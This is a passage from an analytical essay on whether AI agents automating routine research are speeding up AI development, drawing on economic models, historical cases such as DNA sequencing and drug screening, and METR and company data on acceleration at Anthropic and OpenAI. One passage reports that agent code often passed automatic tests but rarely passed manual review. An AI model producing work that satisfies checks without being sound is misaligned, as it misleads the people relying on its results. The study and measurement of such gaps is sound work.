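|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold |
| 10,000-fold | almost 2-fold | 100-fold |
| Without limit | 2-fold | no limit |

When gains multiply, a 1% improvement in AI's component raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, no matter how much AI has already improved that component. Growth can then continue even if people never improve the other component. But the loop is half as strong as it would be if AI improved both components. If the other links stay the same, each point on the capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by about 31%, rather than 15%, for the acceleration to sustain itself.

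AI development probably includes both cases. A training run needs working software, a network design and enough memory, and none of these can replace the others. But better data can partly make up for an older design. In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of data improvements gave a 12-fold gain. At that rate, data work would take about 14 years to match the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer at 2023 scale. If AI made the data work 10 times as fast, it would take less than a year and a half. This estimate combines figures from models of very different sizes. It also holds only if data can keep improving at the same rate, which may be optimistic because the earliest gains came from steps like filtering out bad web pages.

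In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for a more radical kind of replacement. He claims that AI research rewards the same persistent search for useful combinations that AI has already used to solve hard problems in mathematics. Patel cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If a large enough search through existing ideas can produce the next Transformer, progress does not depend on a separate human contribution that could slow it down. But the two-year delay could equally mean that the ingredients were available and nobody had thought to combine them in the right way.

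### How strong are the returns to research?

The case for self-sustaining acceleration depends largely on estimates of the returns to research. In Eth and Davidson's example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, which lets the same chips run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers, it arrives in 1.5 months, and later doublings come faster still. If this second pattern continued indefinitely, progress would become infinite after eight months, though in reality some physical limit would end it first.

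Progress speeds up in this example if the returns to research are above 1. Eth and Davidson cite estimates by Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They raise their overall range to between 1 and 4 to allow for post-training and for abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed supply of chips, because researchers' compute was growing during the years the estimates cover.

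If the returns to research were below 1, progress would slow only gradually. Suppose efficiency were doubling every month when full automation began, and the returns were 0.7. Each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but efficiency would still rise about 30-fold in the first year.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of the returns to research, which average between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would be 10 times as fast after about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates are very uncertain, and in two of the three areas the 90% range includes values below 1. The calculation also uses a λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. That is hard to reconcile with duplicated work, which should keep λ at 1 or below.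 With the same returns but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

These calculations test the stronger claim rather than the perspiration argument. Eth and Davidson assume that AI does all of the research, including choosing directions, so doubling efficiency doubles the whole research workforce. If people still choose the directions, doubling efficiency adds less. On Cunningham and colleagues' generous figure of 9% per point, it raises research effort by about 48%. The acceleration would then sustain itself only if the returns to research were above 1.8, which is near the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed chips.

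### How quickly can each round follow the last?

Ord points out that these models also treat improvement as continuous, although an AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time from one system to the next the generation time, and shows that progress can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

A fixed generation time still allows extremely fast growth. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the improvement doubles each time, from 2-fold to 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold. The total gain is about 1,000-fold in the first year and 67 million-fold in the second. This is much faster than exponential growth, but still finite at every date. Many earlier models omit this possibility because their equations allow nothing between exponential growth and infinite growth.

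Training runs can currently take three months or more, though efficiency gains could shorten them. In Eth and Davidson's example, a 30-fold gain could make training 3 times as fast and leave a 10-fold gain for building a better model. Shorter training runs help less in the perspiration argument, because people also have to judge the results of each generation and decide what to try next, and a generation can't take less time than those decisions.

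Ord also notes that if progress is defined as efficiency, the result is a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the company gets more AI researchers of the same quality. This fits the perspiration argument well, but the benefit of adding more of them depends on how much of the work they can do.

### Lambert's friction and Erdil's doubts

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is automating engineering and will automate basic model research. But Lambert expects the self-improvement loop to weaken at every stage, and predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential".

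One limit is that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the rest of the model. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training is in the last 1 to 3% of performance. Supervision is another limit. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert also expects copies of similar models to keep proposing similar solutions, and company leaders to keep control of the largest experiments.

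These are reasons to expect a growth spurt. Lambert describes an industry that becomes "supercharged at hill climbing" without finding the next major approach, which is close to the two-component model. The prediction of linear progress is harder to test because Lambert doesn't say which measure should be linear. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a steady gain of a few points a year requires training compute or algorithmic efficiency to grow exponentially. Progress that looks linear in test scores could therefore be exponential in efficiency.

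Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who helped write a 2024 survey of methods for estimating returns to research, doubts the evidence more than the mechanism. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast from 27 November (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10 to 20%. Erdil defines this as a loop that improves AI by many orders of magnitude before it fades, using a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed real-world data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

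Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks companies will probably automate the whole research process in 2027, and that today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for so much training data, will then disappear fairly quickly. The forecast depends on AI choosing research directions as well as doing the routine work. If AI never chooses directions, an explosion can't happen the way Kokotajlo expects, and progress could keep accelerating on its own only if routine improvements kept making up for the lack of new directions.

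## What happened when routine research work was automated before?

Biologists, chemists and AI researchers have each made some laborious part of their research hundreds or thousands of times cheaper. Their experience helps test an assumption the economic models have to make, that more routine work leads to more progress. The relevant questions in each case are how much cheaper the work became, whether the field then produced more of what people wanted from it, and what held research back afterwards.

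### DNA sequencing

Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical letters in DNA. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, the cost of sequencing one human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in 2022. That is a 190,000-fold drop, or one halving every 14 months. Computer chips that doubled in power every two years would have improved only about 1,300-fold in that time. Illumina (2025), which makes sequencing machines, gives a price of around $200.

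The cost of DNA sequencing fell most after a change of method, according to figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Until late 2007, the institute's sequencing centres used machines that read pieces of DNA 500 to 600 letters long. In January 2008 they switched to machines that read shorter pieces but vastly more of them at once, and by October the cost had fallen by at least three-quarters. The cost halved 17.5 times between 2001 and 2022, and about 12.5 of those halvings came after January 2008.

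Cheap sequencing has been useful. Doctors can often find the faulty gene behind a child's rare disease, and vaccine designers could start work within days of Chinese scientists publishing the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. But the effect on treatments as a whole is much smaller than the fall in cost. The FDA, the US drug regulator, approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007, and half of the 46 were for rare diseases. Jack Scannell, a former investment analyst who now runs a biotechnology company, explains this pattern in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* by arguing that genetics has helped most where a disease has a simple genetic cause, and much less with common diseases. A count of approvals is a crude measure, since it gives a vaccine for billions of people the same weight as a drug for a few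 hundred. Drugs also take years to develop, so some of the benefit may be still to come.

Interpretation became the next limit. NHGRI's cost per genome leaves out the work of assembling the pieces, finding the variants and deciding what they mean. In 2010, two years after the steepest fall in price, the geneticist Elaine Mardis published a commentary titled "The $1,000 genome, the $100,000 analysis?" Software has since made much of that analysis cheaper, but nobody can learn what a variant does in a living person just by reading more DNA.

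AI companies could run into the same problem if agents produce results faster than researchers can tell which ones matter. But AI researchers can check an interpretation by training another model, which may take days, while a geneticist needs years. A better AI model can also help build the next one, whereas a sequenced genome does not help anyone build a better sequencing machine.

### Drug discovery

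To find a drug, chemists make many compounds and test them, first on isolated proteins or cells, then on animals and finally on people. From the 1980s, companies automated the early part of this search. Combinatorial chemistry joins chemical building blocks in many combinations, and high-throughput screening uses robots to test the resulting compounds. In a 2012 article in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, Scannell and colleagues reported that combinatorial chemistry had increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold, and that screening had cut the cost of testing compounds against proteins by a factor of ten since the mid-1990s.

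Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending halved roughly every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a hundredfold decline. Scannell and colleagues called this Eroom's law, from Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. US approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 drugs a year and companies did not approve fewer projects, but research spending kept rising.

Scannell and colleagues gave four explanations:

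- New drugs have to compete with a growing stock of cheap and effective older ones. They call this the "better than the Beatles" problem.
- Regulators have become more cautious, usually after a scandal, and seldom relax the rules again.
- Companies got used to solving problems with more money and staff, because returns were good for so long.
- Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening raise the odds that a drug will work in people.

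Only the last of these is about automating routine work, so the decline does not show that screening was useless. Costs might have risen even faster without it.

### Better tests against more tests

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, developed the last explanation into a mathematical model. The model depends on a test's predictive validity, which is how closely its ranking of candidates matches the ranking they would have in patients. They measure this as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

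A simplified version of their model shows why this matters so much. Suppose a company tests some candidates and picks the one with the best score, and that scores and true quality both follow a bell curve. The pick's expected quality is then the correlation multiplied by the expected best score. The table gives it in standard deviations above the average candidate:

| Correlation between test and outcome | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
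|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.64 |

A test with a correlation of 0.4 finds about as good a drug among 1,000 candidates as a test with a correlation of 0.3 finds among 100,000. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing ten times as many candidates. Scannell and Bosley found similar results with a fuller model, in which a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the number of candidates tested when successes were rare.

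They suspect that drug companies' tests got worse over the decades because companies stopped using the good ones once those had led to effective drugs. For example, tests on infected animals predicted well which antibiotics would cure people. The resulting drugs became cheap generics, so there was little money in looking for more, and companies moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which animal and laboratory tests predict poorly. If so, screening got faster just as its results were becoming less informative. This is still a hypothesis, since it is hard to measure how well a test predicts until many drugs have succeeded or failed in people. But Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that around 90% of projects fail in human trials. Presumably nearly all of those drugs had worked in animals or cells.

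The decline stopped in about 2010. Scannell describes the trend since then as flat in the interview and as a modest improvement in the earlier Eroom's law essay, which links the improvement to rare diseases. Genetics gives researchers better tests for those diseases, so the model can also explain the improvement, but each new drug now has fewer eligible patients. For a group of large companies, however, Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the cost of bringing a late-stage drug to market at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. Yearly approvals have only about doubled since 2010.

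Some of these difficulties have no real equivalent in AI research. An AI company does not need ten years of human trials to learn whether a training method works. The "better than the Beatles" problem partly applies, because a new method has to add something to all the existing ones. The four refinements to the Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a much smaller gain together than their separate results implied.

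Predictive validity applies directly to AI research, with small training runs in place of the mice. An AI that runs a hundred times as many small experiments should find many of the improvements that help equally at any size. For improvements that depend on scale, the extra experiments may mostly produce more misleading results. Scannell warns that when AI is used in drug research, poor biological data "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". AI companies can find out which tests to trust much sooner than drug companies can, though, because they train a new large model every few months and can compare it with the results predicted from the small runs.

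### More papers and narrower topics

In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between effort and results across science. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress, by the measures they collect, stayed constant or slowed. For example, about 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1970 were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only about half were. This could mean that great discoveries have become rarer, or only that they take longer to recognise.

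They suggest that the growing number of papers is itself part of the cause. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, so when more are published, scientists focus on work that is already famous and overlook unusual ideas. Universities also reward people for publishing a lot, which favours safe projects. On this view, using AI to write more papers wouldn't speed up progress, just as adding lanes to a highway doesn't help when the delay is at a toll booth.

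The measures of progress are weak, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. One of them rates how "disruptive" a paper is based on how later papers cite it, and by that measure the AlphaFold paper, which led to a Nobel Prize, isn't disruptive. Progress might also have slowed simply because the easier discoveries are gone. In that case extra output would still help, but less than it used to. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains the slowdown within some fields at best, because new fields with easy discoveries keep opening up.

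Their argument is weaker for AI companies than for universities. As they point out, commercial software engineers find mistakes sooner than scientists do, because a bug shows up in tests or customers complain about it, while a wrong result in a journal can go unnoticed for years. A company also doesn't have to reward its staff for the number of experiments they run. But the limit on attention applies to everyone, and Anthropic's code review bottleneck is an example.

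In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for the effects of AI in 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to classify whether the research in each paper had used AI, based on the title and abstract. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. About 311,000 papers, or 0.75% of the total, were classified as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

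To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which Hao and colleagues take as a sign that researchers were crowding around popular problems without building on each other's work.

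Neither result shows what AI caused. People who publish a lot have more chances to use AI in at least one paper, and ambitious scientists may take up new tools earlier. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. They measured the narrowing by comparing papers that used AI with papers that didn't, and papers that share any specialised tool might cover fewer topics than papers in general. If AI made extra papers possible without displacing others, science as a whole could still have covered more topics.

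Individual output was three times higher, but there was no sign of a wider search. That gap is suggestive for the perspiration argument, though most of the data predate large language models, and Hao and colleagues left out computer science. They also found that AI use was concentrated in topics with plenty of data, such as protein structure, where the concentration paid off.

### Protein structure

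A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. For decades, the main way to find the shape was X-ray crystallography. Researchers purify the protein, coax it into forming a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern. Max Perutz spent more than twenty years on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Scannell and Bosley cite an estimate that the hours needed to calculate a structure fell at least a thousandfold over 50 years. Even so, researchers still had to work out each protein's structure separately.

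Researchers deposited the protein structures they found by experiment in the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 with seven structures and had about 170,000 by 2020. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on these structures. In 2020, AlphaFold predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments do. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold also depended on cheap DNA sequencing. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes together with a matching mutation in the other. A program can therefore compare the same protein across many species to work out which parts are probably close together. That takes many sequences, which nobody had before the price of sequencing fell. Many of the people who collected them did so for other purposes.

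In this case, routine work led to something far beyond its immediate results, but the data weren't enough without new ideas. DeepMind had entered an earlier AlphaFold in the 2018 round of a contest to predict unpublished protein structures. It won, but its median score on the hardest proteins was just under 60 out of 100. The redesigned version scored 87 two years later. The data bank had grown only modestly in between, so most of the improvement must have come from the new design, which used attention, as the Transformer does, and produced a three-dimensional structure directly. People had also made important choices long before, such as keeping all structures in one public collection and testing predictions in a blind contest.

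*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, calling AlphaFold the equivalent of "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The number seems to come from multiplying 200 million structures by about five years each. That is an estimate of the labour needed to find the structures by experiment, but most of those proteins would never have been worth five years of a doctoral student's time. For drugs, Scannell counts protein folding as real progress but thinks the areas where AI has advanced most are rarely the ones that hold drug research back. A structure can help a chemist design a molecule that fits a protein, but it doesn't show whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

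AI research might develop its own version of the Protein Data Bank. Agents that run thousands of experiments and record them in a standard form could produce the data for a model that predicts the results of large training runs from small ones. Routine work would then be worth more than its immediate gains. Someone would still have to decide what to record, and the Protein Data Bank took almost fifty years to lead to AlphaFold.

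### Neural architecture search

AI researchers have also tried to automate how they vary designs in their own field. Clark mentions such programs when arguing that machines can do much of what looks like intuition. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. Their program proposed a network design, trained it to recognise small pictures, and used the accuracy score to improve its next proposals. It tried 12,800 designs on 800 chips, and the best was about as accurate as the leading human designs.

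In 2018, another Google team cut the computing needed for a search by a factor of about a thousand. The team had all the candidate designs share one set of parameters, so the program no longer had to train each design from scratch.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared automated search with choosing designs at random. They drew random designs from the same menu of parts and stopped training the weak ones early. On two standard tests, one with pictures and one with text, this did at least as well as the low-compute 2018 method. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Kaicheng Yu, Christian Sciuto and colleagues likewise found that leading search programs did about as well as random choice on average. Part of the trouble was that the designs shared parameters, which made the quick scores rank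 them differently than full training did. As with drug screening, the test had come to need far fewer resources but predicted the final result much less well.

If random designs do nearly as well as those a program chooses, most of their quality comes from the set of options, which people wrote. The 2016 program could choose the size of a filter or which layers to connect, but it could not have found the Transformer however long it ran, because attention was not among its options.

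Later searches began with the Transformer and improved it a little. In 2019, David So and colleagues at Google produced the Evolved Transformer, which beat the original at every size they tested, with the largest advantage at the smallest size. In 2021, So and colleagues ran another search and found that squaring the output of a common activation function reduced the compute needed to train language models. Entrants in the GPT-2 speed run later adopted this change. These searches produced useful incremental improvements, as the perspiration argument would predict.

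None of the designs found by automated search replaced the hand-designed Transformer. Searches need thousands of trials, so they have to be run on small models, which are a poor guide to a design whose advantage grows with scale. Engineers had also already adapted their software and chips to the standard Transformer, so a design that was slightly better in a small test wasn't worth the effort of switching.

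Today's AI agents are much less restricted, because they can read the literature and write any code they like instead of combining a fixed set of parts. They still need trials that take little enough compute to run often but are close enough to full scale to be informative. The older programs also got no better at searching when they found something, since even a more accurate image classifier could not propose network designs. A better language model can propose them, so even a small discovery may make the next search more effective.

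## How much routine AI research is automated today, and has progress sped up?

The automated searches of the 2010s could do little more than vary a network's design. Premise 2 of the perspiration argument is the much broader claim that AI can now do incremental research work in general, from writing code to repairing failed runs. OpenAI and Anthropic published internal figures in 2026 that help test that claim. If the whole argument is right, those companies should also be improving their models faster than before.

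### What agents finish on their own

The most direct evidence is how often AI agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Success rates vary widely around the average, depending on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Both kinds of task are routine because someone else has set the goal. So premise 2 already holds for some "perspiration" tasks and clearly fails for others.

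An agent that sometimes fails can still save time, though less than its success rate might suggest. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and the person has to redo every failure from scratch. With a success rate of 79%, the person spends an average of 58 minutes per task, about a third of the old time. At 46% the average is 117 minutes, and at 25% it is 155, a saving of only 25 minutes. The savings would be larger if the person could reuse parts of the failed attempts.

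Longer tasks need more supervision. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that a person had stepped in at least once in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This matters for premise 4 because a researcher who has to keep stepping in cannot steer 20 projects. The rates are approximate because an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so if they hand over harder tasks as the agents get better, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement.

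Delegated work has grown very fast. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 by the November report, with the heaviest users reaching $23,000.

Most of this is perspiration. OpenAI sorted what its agents wrote by phase of research, and very little of it was high-level planning. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and help with technical problems and monitoring grew a good deal afterwards. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

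Anthropic reports a similar trend. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic thinks would normally have taken two to three days. This is almost exactly the "see what breaks, fix it" work that Favaro and Clark describe. The 76% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic sorted tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by how long they would take a person.

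Outside tests also show rapid improvement, but their tasks are becoming too easy. METR estimates the length of software task a model can complete half the time. According to Anthropic, this rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

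### From 3 times to 52 times as fast

Anthropic also gives every model it releases the same small research task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

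This is strong evidence for premise 2 where the goal is fixed and a program can check the result within minutes. Anthropic warns that it does not mean the company can now train its models 52 times as fast, because the size of the gain depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code behind a large training run, since each percentage point saved there is worth a lot of money. The figure is useful for comparing models on the same starting code, or a model with a person.

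The human benchmark also has a time limit, which makes the model look slightly better by comparison. Nobody has published how far a good engineer would get with this code in a month. In the GPT-2 speed run, METR's agents stopped finding improvements long before the human entrants did.

### More code per person

If agents do so much of the routine work, each employee should be producing more. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's code and the code not credited to Claude includes files that other software generated automatically.

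Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. A rough calculation shows how large the overstatement might be. Suppose coding and the rest of a researcher's work each have a weight of one-half, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. Producing eight times as much code, with the rest unchanged, would then multiply research output by 2.8. If half of the code is padding or of little use, output would only double.

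Employees themselves gave a higher estimate. When Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, the median answer was a fourfold gain from working with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which sensibly excludes extra tools and tidying-up that people do because it has become easy. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

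We have good reasons to discount such estimates. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR let software developers use AI on some of their tasks and not on others. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI was making them faster. METR also found that an agent's code often passed all the automatic tests on these tasks but very rarely passed a manual review. The 19% figure is out of date because AI systems have improved greatly since then, but the trial still shows that people can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

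METR has struggled to repeat the experiment. By early 2026, so many developers refused to work without AI that the people it helped most were probably dropping out, which would bias the result downwards. METR instead surveyed technical workers, who put their gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the answer from Anthropic's researchers. Both answers could be right, because Anthropic's staff had a better model and may be more skilled at using it, but they may also be more inclined to believe in it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and objected to its sample size, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research.

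### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work

The claim that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development is consistent with Claude writing over 80% of the code, because the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes AI-led research as a metric of how far AI is building its own next version, "as opposed to being built by humans". An engineer who directs Claude all week and merges only Claude's code adds to the 80%, but may well still be leading the project.

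The 26% figure is therefore a poor test of premise 2, which requires only that AI do the work, not lead it. It also doesn't measure a speed-up or a share of progress. It will mainly be useful for tracking change over time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to AI than the first 26% was, and OpenAI's results on inference code are a reason to doubt that.

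### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether progress has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

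Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main calculation. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR fitted one line to the scores of models from before October 2025 and another to the scores of models since then, including unreleased ones. The later line is 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

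Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

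This finding applies to the well-specified tasks that tests cover. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far it extends to messier work. This limitation matters for the perspiration argument because extra routine labour, such as building thousands of practice tasks with checkable answers, should help most with the abilities that these tests measure.

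Outsiders can check only part of the case, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster. Mowshowitz infers from this that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

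The estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on serial labour acceleration, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

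If Tadepalli is right to count growth in research compute as a separate cause, AI alone would have brought the pace to less than 1.5. Counting compute separately suits the perspiration argument better, because it isolates what automated labour has produced without extra chips.

The earliest part of the acceleration seems to have had causes other than AI. METR thinks such causes probably influenced the rise in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying that it had interviewed the people responsible and was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research without significant help from AI. Anthropic would not describe the advance publicly. The analysis also shows that the estimated speed-up depends heavily on where the trend is assumed to bend, as Anthropic's own data gave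 a figure of either 1.86 or 4.28 times.

If people made an important discovery just before the pace doubled, some of the doubling may have come from that discovery rather than from routine work. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether this happened, because the advance could equally have come from a long series of small fixes.

A discovery of this kind should produce a jump followed by a return to the old pace. The data can defensibly be read that way if only released models are counted. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out, since their results keep rising faster than the old trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. On that view, progress sped up, but by less than METR's single line suggests.

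### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that automation caused this, rather than more compute or other inputs.

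In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

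At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company confirmed that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is weaker evidence than it first appears because it is a forecast, though by people with a great deal of inside information, and adds no new measurement of how much AI had sped up research by November.

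### Why eight times the code gives twice the pace

Cotra argues that doubling the whole company's pace is a large gain, even next to an eightfold increase in code output, because AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of 2 to achieve it.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose algorithms used to supply half of total progress. To double the total rate, their contribution has to triple, from one half to one and a half times the old total. If they used to supply two-thirds, their contribution has to rise 2.5-fold.

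Researchers' labour is also only one of the inputs to better algorithms, along with compute for experiments. When the two have equal weight, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. At the weight of one-third suggested by spending on pay, it takes 27 times. This table extends Cotra's calculation, with experimental compute growing as before:

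| Algorithms' share of earlier progress | Rise in algorithmic progress needed | Labour needed at a weight of one-half | Labour needed at a weight of one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold |
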